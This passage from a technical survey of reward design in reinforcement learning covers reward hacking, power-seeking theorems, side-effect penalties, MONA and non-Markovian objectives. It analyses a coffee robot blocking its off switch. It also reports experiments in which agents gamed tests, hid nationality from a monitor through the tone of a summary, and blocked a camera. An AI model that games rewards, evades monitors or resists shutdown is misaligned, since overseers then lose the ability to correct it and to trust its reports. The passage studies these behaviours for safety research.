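Tuning also tied rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' success during training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). A reward tuned at one discount factor may therefore need retuning at another. These results all come from one toy task, and participants had an hour, which is less time than they would have on a real project.

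### When a rough reward is safe to improve

Researchers call a written reward a *proxy* when it stands in for a *true reward* that captures what people want. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is impossible. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

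J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true return worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1 point, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. Omitting rooms is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room.

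Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The proxy gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If a proxy is unhackable over all policies, including random ones, then either it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The proof is simplest for a robot that can flip a coin once, at the start, to choose between the best policy and the worst:

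1. Any other policy has the same true return as some mixture of best and worst, say one with probability α of the best.
2. It also has the same proxy return as some mixture, say one with probability β.
3. If α and β differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable.
4. If the rewards are unhackable, α and β must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies the same way.

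The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an optimiser will find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They also describe more direct evidence. In 2022 Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy that omits some relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each further gain in a feature is worth less than the last and takes more away from the other features.

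*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. It assumes an ordinary reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts an optimised policy as hacking only if it earns less true reward than the reference. In the office, faster coffee is correlated with a happier user as long as the robot walks around the vase. The shortcut breaks that correlation, and it counts as hacking if the user would rather give up 1.97 points' worth of coffee than lose the vase. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method of correcting a reward with feedback prevents hacking in this sense.

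### Keeping options open

Breaking a vase to save a step takes little foresight. A planner that looks further ahead can also find actions that earn nothing now but make later rewards easier to get. Turner, Smith and colleagues study the most general kind of these, actions that keep many options open, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, revised 2021).

Take a robot that must either switch off for good or enter a hallway, from which it will pick one of n rooms and stay there. Suppose nobody knows its reward function, so each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Let x be the reward for being off, y the reward for the hallway and M the highest reward among the rooms. Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ shows that the hallway is better when

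(1 − γ)y + γM > x.

Because x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below the left-hand side is the average of the left-hand side:

(1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1).

| Rooms | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 74.5% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

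At γ = 0, only the next state counts, so the number of rooms makes no difference. The larger γ is, the more the choice of rooms is worth.

Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind without assuming that rewards are random. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. If there are five rooms and an off state, and the six rewards are all different, the off state gets the highest reward in one sixth of the arrangements. An agent that maximises average reward avoids the off state in the other five sixths.

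One of their theorems holds at every discount factor, but it requires everything the agent could do after the narrower choice to have an exact match among the things it could do after the wider one. The office example would meet this condition if the robot could also stay in the hallway. Another theorem covers only average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. It compares just the places where the agent can end up, so it applies to many more environments, including most models in which being shut down is a state with no way out.

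The *power* of a state is the average, over possible reward functions, of the best reward per step the agent can achieve from then on. In the example, power is 0.5 in the off state and n/(n + 1) in the hallway.

Turner and colleagues also remark that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. The coffee robot breaks it because its reward is unusual. That reward depends on only a few features, which leave out the vase, so states that differ only in the vase get the same reward. Most rearrangements of the reward would give those states different rewards. We can therefore infer little about a particular reward function from a result about most of them.

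### Why a coffee robot might block its off switch

We can work out the off-switch case directly for the coffee reward. Suppose the user is waiting for coffee, the robot is holding nothing, and the robot earns 3 points per step once the coffee has arrived. Let V be the value of carrying on undisturbed. With probability q, someone will switch the robot off on the next step, so the coffee will never come and the robot will earn nothing more. The robot can instead spend one step blocking the switch.

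- Getting the coffee now is worth (1 − q)V.
- Blocking the switch first is worth γV, because everything happens one step later.

Blocking is better when q > 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 the robot blocks the switch if the chance of being switched off is above 10%, and at γ = 0.99 if it is above 1%. At γ = 0 it never does. If the robot faced the same risk on later steps, blocking would be better at even lower values of q.

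The reward has no term for staying on. The robot blocks the switch because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, and almost any other job would give it the same reason. The user's wish to stop the robot has zero weight in the reward, as the vase does. The robot loses its reason to block the switch if a colleague would bring the coffee just as quickly, or if the rewards make being off better than working, as they did for the robot with only penalties in the previous section. To block the switch, the robot also needs a model that includes the switch and an action that affects it.

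### Objections to the option-keeping results

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes what the theorems imply about AI systems taking control from people. Power here means the ability to achieve goals, which an agent could seek in order to benefit people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

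Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count reward functions. Suppose the designer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. With 100 such states and five rooms, the highest of 105 random rewards falls in Dreamland 95% of the time. By the same reasoning, most reward functions now favour a robot that is effectively off. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad accepts this, but points out that the reply gives up the counting argument, because the conclusion then depends on what the agent values rather than on the number of states.

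The most serious objection is that we can learn little about trained agents by rearranging rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have ended up with it. Training also selects some rewards over others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good rewards and that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the whole state. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

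These objections weaken claims about what most agents will do, but they don't affect the calculation for the coffee robot, which uses one known reward and one known model. For a real system, the question is whether training has produced something that plans this way.

### Penalties for side effects

One remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, without listing what it might change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β times a measure of how far the current state is from a baseline state. Their preferred measure is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

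d = average of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

where R(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. If half of all states contain an intact vase, breaking the vase makes that half unreachable, and d is about 0.5. The earlier one-off threshold of 2.43 points then means that any β above 4.86 protects the vase. A job that requires breaking something, such as making an omelette, can still go ahead if its reward is large enough.

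The choice of baseline can create new problems:

- **The starting state.** The agent may stop changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test environment, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** An agent that has earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.
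- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action.** This avoids both problems, but the agent must predict delayed effects, such as a vase that will fall off the belt two steps later.

In small grid environments, Krakovna and colleagues found that combining the last baseline with their measure avoided the bad behaviour they tested for. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

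Their own measure also has a weakness when it weights every state equally. With many vases, breaking the first makes half the states unreachable, the second a further quarter, and the tenth about a thousandth. A robot that has already broken nine therefore has almost no incentive to avoid breaking the tenth.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call this method *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies extra reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ, which can be random, and the agent learns the best action values Qᵢ for each. The penalty for an action a, compared with doing nothing (∅), is

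λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Breaking a vase lowers the value of every goal that involves the vase, so it will lower the value the agent can obtain under some of the random rewards. Five random rewards were enough in a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. The penalty also counts increases in ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue other goals.

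The version without a model nevertheless failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch. If it did nothing on the first, it could still disable the switch on the second, so for a goal that gives 1 point per step for staying on, the comparison showed a difference of only 1 point. The full difference between staying on and being off was 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the test's γ of 0.996. Versions that predicted several steps ahead were meant to fix this.

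The method is also sensitive to its settings. A low γ penalises ordinary movement, because the extra values then depend mostly on what is nearby. If λ is above 1 and reaching the goal ends the run, the agent never reaches it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Knox and colleagues caution that penalties for side effects can have the same problems as other added rewards.

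### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. It then works out which true rewards would make that choice likely, and avoids states whose reward differs between those candidates.

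Suppose the designer wrote the coffee reward for an office without a vase. The reward would have worked equally well whether the user values vases at 0, 5 or 50 points, so it gives no information about which value is right. If these values are equally likely, the expected loss from breaking a vase on step 2 is 0.81 × 18.3 = 14.9 points, far more than the 1.97 points the shortcut gains. If the user were equally likely to love or hate the vase, its average value would be 0, and only a cautious planner would walk around it.

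*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced reward hacking and describes how a robot can ask the user about uncertain states. Booth and colleagues' results support the underlying assumption, since many of their experts wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones.

The method needs a lot of information, however. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know, among other things, which rewards the designer could have chosen and what behaviour each one produces. The paper writes the proxy as a weighted sum of known features, so a robot with no feature for vases can't be uncertain about them. If the designer's own office had a vase on the shortest route and the designer forgot it, the robot would wrongly take the omission as evidence that vases don't matter. A cautious robot also avoids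 unfamiliar things that would have turned out well.

### Short horizons with human approval

A third approach removes the agent's own foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed this in *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, which is the same as setting γ = 0. That reward includes an approval score from an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later, so any long-term plan has to make sense to the overseer. A robot with γ = 0 has no reason of its own to block its off switch, and would block it only if the overseer approved.

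Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for each test its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the measured reward was lower.

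In the loan application experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. The monitor had little effect on training, since accidentally reversing its penalty didn't change the overall result.

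Farquhar and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could push in two boxes if it blocked the camera first. The agent behaved as intended when it looked only one step ahead, but it learned to block the camera when given a longer horizon. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the job, though some horizons gave good results without cheating even with a lot of noise.

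These are the clearest measurements from 2025 and 2026 in the work discussed here, although Farquhar and colleagues built the settings to make cheating possible and told the coding model to start out as a bad programmer. They also bear on another of Thorstad's arguments, that language models understand instructions too well to exploit a badly written goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But the Gemini model learned to exploit a flawed reward, and a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what it will do after training on one.

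MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss too great for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

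MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Breaking the vase also takes only one step, so a MONA robot would walk around it only if the overseer knew about the vase and penalised that step.

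## Objectives that a discounted sum cannot express

The designer can protect a vase by adding a term to the reward. Some instructions can't be added this way, because they concern when things happen or how long they last. Boutilier and colleagues give the examples of having the lab tidy as soon as possible after 9:00 tomorrow morning and never leaving mail in the mailroom for more than ten minutes.

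Both conflict with *time-separability*, the assumption that the value of a course of events is a simple combination, usually a sum, of the rewards and costs of its steps. This assumption resembles additive independence, but applies to steps instead of features.

### A deadline and a time limit

Suppose each step lasts a minute, and compare four 20-minute periods that differ only in when mail is waiting: never, in minutes 1 to 10, in minutes 11 to 20, or throughout. The user is equally happy with the first three and objects only to the fourth. Let a be the discounted effect on the return of having mail waiting in the first ten minutes, and b the effect in the last ten. Compared with no mail, the four periods score 0, a, b and a + b. For the first three to score equally, a and b must both be 0, so the fourth also scores 0, whatever the choice of reward and γ.

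A penalty of 1 point for each minute that mail is waiting will make the robot hurry, but it doesn't express the rule. Apart from discounting, one letter that waits 20 minutes adds the same penalty as two that wait 10 minutes each.

The six features don't include the time, so a tidy lab earns the same reward at 8:30 as at 9:30. Penalizing an untidy lab only from 9:00 onwards isn't enough, because the robot would lose reward for a mess that people made at noon, long after it had done what the user asked.

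The designer can handle both cases by adding information to the state. For the mail, a timer with 12 values (no mail, 1 to 10 minutes, more than 10) replaces the yes-or-no mailbox feature, and the robot loses points while the timer is past ten. For the lab, the state needs a clock and a record of whether the lab has been tidy at any time since 9:00. The robot then loses a point for each minute after 9:00 until the record changes to yes.

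| Added to the state | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 |
| Mail timer | 2,400 |
| Clock with 1,440 minutes, and the record | 1,152,000 |
| All three | 6,912,000 |

Boutilier and colleagues also note that the actions become more awkward to describe. Moving to the hallway now has to advance the clock and the timer as well.

### Rewards that depend on history

A designer who adds such features by hand has to work out what the robot needs to remember. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) automated this step. The designer attaches rewards to formulas about the past, and an algorithm builds an equivalent MDP whose states include the necessary memory. The same researchers followed this with *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997).

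The formulas use *past temporal logic*, which adds two operators to ordinary logic, as *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains. "Previously f" means f was true one step ago. "f since g" means g was true at some point and f has been true ever since. The deadline becomes "the lab is tidy now, and previously it had been untidy since 9:00". This formula is true only once, when the lab first becomes tidy, so discounting gives the robot a reason to hurry.

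A *reward machine* is a more visual way to write the same kind of reward. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. As *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it, the machine's current state determines which reward function applies. One example from that paper pays 1 point for bringing coffee to the office without stepping on any decorations. It needs four internal states:

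| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged, and the machine never leaves "Finished" or "Failed". Arriving at the office is worth 1 point or nothing, depending on what the robot did earlier, so a reward based only on the robot's location can't express this. A reward based on both the location and the machine's state can, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning still work, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out. Including the machine's state multiplies the number of states by at most four.

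The machine can also help an agent learn. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a two-state machine for mail delivery, in which the robot must collect the letter before it can earn a reward for delivering it. If the agent can observe the machine's state, that state shows that the task has two stages.

Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can't count without limit. It can check whether mail has waited ten minutes, but not whether the robot has brought exactly as many cups as the user has ever ordered.

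### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a reward can express when the states are fixed and the designer can't add memory. They considered three ways to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
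- a ranking of courses of events of a fixed length, which may also be incomplete

They proved that for each kind, some tasks have no suitable reward. One example is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the office robot patrols its ring of five rooms and the user accepts "always clockwise" and "always counterclockwise", but no mixture of the two. If both policies are optimal, then both directions are optimal actions in every room, so a robot that shuttles between the hallway and the lab is optimal too. Adding the direction of the last move to the state solves the problem but doubles the number of states.

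Relaxing the requirement doesn't help here. Abel and colleagues also considered a version in which acceptable policies may have different values, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. It must still be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. This is because policy improvement can reach the best policy through single changes that each raise the value, and any policy better than an acceptable one must itself be acceptable. The two patrols differ in all five rooms, and every policy between them is an unacceptable mixture, so they fail this condition.

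In another of their counterexamples, only one of two policies is acceptable, although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, but this is less troubling because both produce the same behaviour.

For a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm either finds a reward or shows that none exists:

1. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. One acceptable policy for the full office has at most 400 × 7 = 2,800 such neighbours.
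2. For each policy on either list, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. Call this number ρ(s, a). The policy's value is then Σ ρ(s, a)R(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every neighbour to be worse by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible, with the rewards kept within fixed limits. If the largest ε is above 0, the solution is a suitable reward. Otherwise none exists.

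Checking the neighbours is enough because any path of improvements from a worse policy to the best one must pass through a neighbour. The method takes polynomial time, but it may return fractional rewards such as 0.37. Abel and colleagues show that, for rankings of policies, the problem becomes NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1.

A reward that works in one building can also fail in another. Suppose a robot should press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first building, button 1 keeps the robot in the same room and button 2 moves it to the other, so the designer can reward being in room 1. In the second building the buttons are swapped, and the designer has to reward being in room 2. No single reward for being in a room produces the right behaviour in both.

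Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward was higher under the relaxed version and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks by picking policies at random, so these shares don't measure how often a designer will run into the problem.

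*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward made up of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares other ways of writing objectives. Even in an environment with two states and two actions, reward machines and temporal logic can express a ranking of policies that no ordinary reward can. Average reward cannot express a second ranking, in which the policies differ only in actions they take at most once.

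### What preferences must satisfy

Economists asked which preferences lead to discounting. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over endless streams of consumption. His central postulate, *stationarity*, is that if two streams have the same first step, removing that step and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which stream is better.

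If the value of a stream is a weighted sum, w₀u(x₀) + w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …, stationarity requires the trade-off between steps 1 and 2 to match the one between steps 0 and 1, so w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀. The same holds for every later pair of steps, so each weight is γ times the one before. Koopmans derives impatience for broad classes of streams without assuming a sum, from postulates that include continuity, stationarity and a requirement that the first step matters. A further independence postulate leads to the discounted sum, though the postulates don't determine γ.

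*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* rejects that last postulate, which prevents the trade-off between the first two steps from depending on how well things go afterwards. If each step is a generation, the postulate makes a sacrifice by the present generation count the same whether its descendants will be rich or poor. The paper keeps stationarity but gives weight to the present generation's well-being only if the future is better off.

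Koopmans's streams involve no chance. Epstein (1983) extended the approach to risky choices, and Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to agents that act. Pitis assumes seven axioms. Four are versions of the standard ones for choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. The other three apply to plans:

- *Irrelevance of unrealisable actions*: two policies that produce the same behaviour are equally good.
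- *Dynamic consistency*: today's ranking of plans for tomorrow matches the ranking the agent will have tomorrow, before it learns how today's action turned out.
- *Horizon continuity*: what happens after step n matters less and less as n grows.

These axioms imply a Bellman equation, but with a discount factor Γ(s, a) that may differ for each state and action:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of the next state).

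To show that a fixed γ can't replace it, Pitis imagines an endless walk along a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. An MDP with γ = 0.9 that gives the best plans their correct values assigns −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle path, which reverses their order. The order is also wrong at every other fixed γ.

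The factor Γ can exceed 1 for some actions. Epstein ruled this out by assuming that every possible stream has a bounded value, an assumption that fails if the agent can repeat such an action forever. Pitis replies that an agent needn't assign values to sequences that can't occur, such as a chess game in which White plays the pawn move e4 on every turn.

A planner that always finds the best plan loses nothing by using a fixed γ. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward reproduces the best plan and its values exactly. That reward can still misrank worse plans, which matters for agents that never find the best one.

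Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The hypothesis in the title, due to Richard Sutton, is that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals. Their setting is preferences over histories, and they add one axiom to the standard four. In terms of utilities, it requires

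u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where t is any single step and A and B are any two continuations. Putting the same step in front of both may shrink the difference between them, but never reverses it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of t alone. This is a discounted sum. If γ(t) is the same number for every step, it is the ordinary kind.

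The patrolling robot breaks the new axiom because a clockwise move is the better continuation after a clockwise move but the worse one after a counterclockwise move. The ten-minute rule also breaks it, because one more minute of waiting is harmless after two minutes but forbidden after ten. In both cases, adding the relevant part of the past to the state restores the axiom.

### Objections to the standard axioms

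Some critics reject *completeness*, the requirement that, for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. If two outcomes can't be compared, giving each a single number misrepresents them, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal in a definite order.

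Explicit constraints, which Meinert and colleagues recommend for serious harms, conflict with the axiom of *independence*. Under this axiom, if plan A is better than plan B, then for any plan C, a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C. Suppose the user wants as many coffee points as possible but allows at most a 10% chance of breaking the vase.

| Plan | Coffee points | Chance of breaking the vase | Allowed |
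|---|---|---|---|
| A: walk around | 10 | 0% | Yes |
| B: take the shortcut | 12 | 20% | No |
| C: stay put | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin flip between B and C | 6 | 10% | Yes |

A beats B because B isn't allowed, but the coin flip between B and C beats the one between A and C.

Constraints can also violate *continuity*. Suppose plan D earns 12 points with exactly a 10% chance of breaking the vase. The user prefers D to A, and A to B. Continuity requires some mixture of D and B to be exactly as good as A, but even a tiny chance of B pushes the mixture over the 10% limit.

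Recording the past doesn't fix this as simply as it fixes the ten-minute rule, because a single course of events can't show whether the robot kept to a 10% limit. The objection to independence therefore seems more serious than the timer examples. One could answer that a sensible user would accept a slightly higher risk to get enough coffee, and a penalty, unlike a hard limit, expresses that preference.

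Risk aversion can also require memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better when λ is above 2. The agent must remember its first reward to do this, so the state must include it.

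### Two discount factors and an abandoned plan

A designer might think that the user is impatient about coffee but not about tidiness, and give each its own discount factor. Suppose the robot must choose between 3 units of coffee, discounted at 0.9 per step, and 1 unit of tidiness, discounted at 0.99. Both are due in t steps. Coffee is better when

3 × 0.9ᵗ > 0.99ᵗ, or 1.1ᵗ < 3, or t < 11.53.

| Steps until both are due | Coffee | Tidiness | Better choice |
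|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.365 | 0.818 | Tidiness |
| 12 | 0.847 | 0.886 | Tidiness |
| 11 | 0.941 | 0.895 | Coffee |
| 1 | 2.700 | 0.990 | Coffee |

Twenty steps ahead, the robot plans to tidy rather than get coffee. Nine steps later, it compares the two again and prefers coffee, although it has learned nothing new. With a single γ, delay would shrink both values by the same factor, so the choice would never change.

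The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of reversal in 1955. People who don't discount at a constant rate will generally want to depart from their own plans when the time comes. Strotz considered two remedies: committing in advance so that a later change of mind has no effect, or choosing only among plans that one will still want to follow.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much an agent can lose through repeated reversals. In its example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9.

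| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But on the next step, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It always intends to start working on the next step, and it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

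Pitis proves that this is unavoidable for any fixed way of combining such objectives. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, if the combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms and are indifferent whenever every objective is, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with constant weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose two plans start at the next step, and their values differ by D₁ under the first objective and D₂ under the second. One step earlier, the combined difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Dynamic consistency requires this to equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂) for a single γ, which is possible for all D₁ and D₂ only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. A household robot has the same problem if it serves a couple and one partner is more patient than the other.

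The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after every step, which adds one number per objective to the state. After nine steps, the weights in the coffee example are 0.9⁹ = 0.387 and 0.99⁹ = 0.914. With 11 steps to go, coffee scores 0.387 × 0.941 = 0.365 and tidiness 0.914 × 0.895 = 0.818. These match the scores calculated at the start, so the robot keeps to its plan.

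Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz studied sums of rewards with different discount factors in 1994. They showed that such a problem may have no optimal policy that depends only on the state. With finitely many states and actions, though, there is always an optimal policy that may change from step to step at first but eventually stays the same. "Play once, then always work" has this form. The policy stops changing because the objective with the highest discount factor eventually outweighs the others. In the coffee example, the weight of tidiness relative to coffee grows by 10% with every step.

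Pitis doubts that an agent should always keep to its first plan, since the preferences at the first step would then govern every later step, and the user's preferences may change. Pitis suggests a compromise in which a number η between 0 and 1 sets how much the weights depend on the past. In a version of the example, the user gradually comes to value an occasional break. At η = 1 the agent plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.20 by the original preferences. At η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by the original preferences, so adapting to the new ones lowers the value by only about 3%.

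### Discount factors that vary with time and state

A discount factor can change over time without causing reversals if it depends on clock time and not on the delay from now. Suppose γ is 0.9 before noon and 0.99 afterwards. A reward at 2:01 then counts 0.99 times as much as the same reward at 2:00, whether the robot compares them at 9:00 or at 1:59. If γ is instead 0.9 for the next ten minutes and 0.99 after that, the ratio is 0.99 at 9:00 but 0.9 at 1:59, so the robot can reverse its plans.

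*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) develops the theory for discount factors that depend on time and on the transition. The weight of a later reward is the product of the factors leading up to it. Some factors may be above 1, provided that the weights along any trajectory add up to no more than a fixed limit and eventually shrink to zero. Chen and Allen compare factors above 1 to Japan's negative interest rates, which lasted from 2016 to 2024.

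Their Bellman equation has the usual form, with the relevant factor in place of γ, and value iteration and a version of Q-learning still converge. The best policy may differ at every step, so the agent needs a clock, as it did for the 9:00 deadline. In a grid world whose rules changed over time, their algorithms found the best routes and ordinary Q-learning didn't, but the test favours their method because ordinary Q-learning has no clock. *AdaGamma* (2026), a more recent method, makes the discount factor depend on the state.

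Chen and Allen present varying factors partly as a way to change the best policy without changing the reward. This makes it harder to predict the robot's behavior from the reward. Suppose the designer sets the factor to 0 for the step on which the user gets coffee. Until then, the robot ignores everything that happens after the delivery. On its way to the office with a full cup, it will walk past a letter it could have picked up to save a second trip, even though the reward still deducts 2 points per step for undelivered mail.
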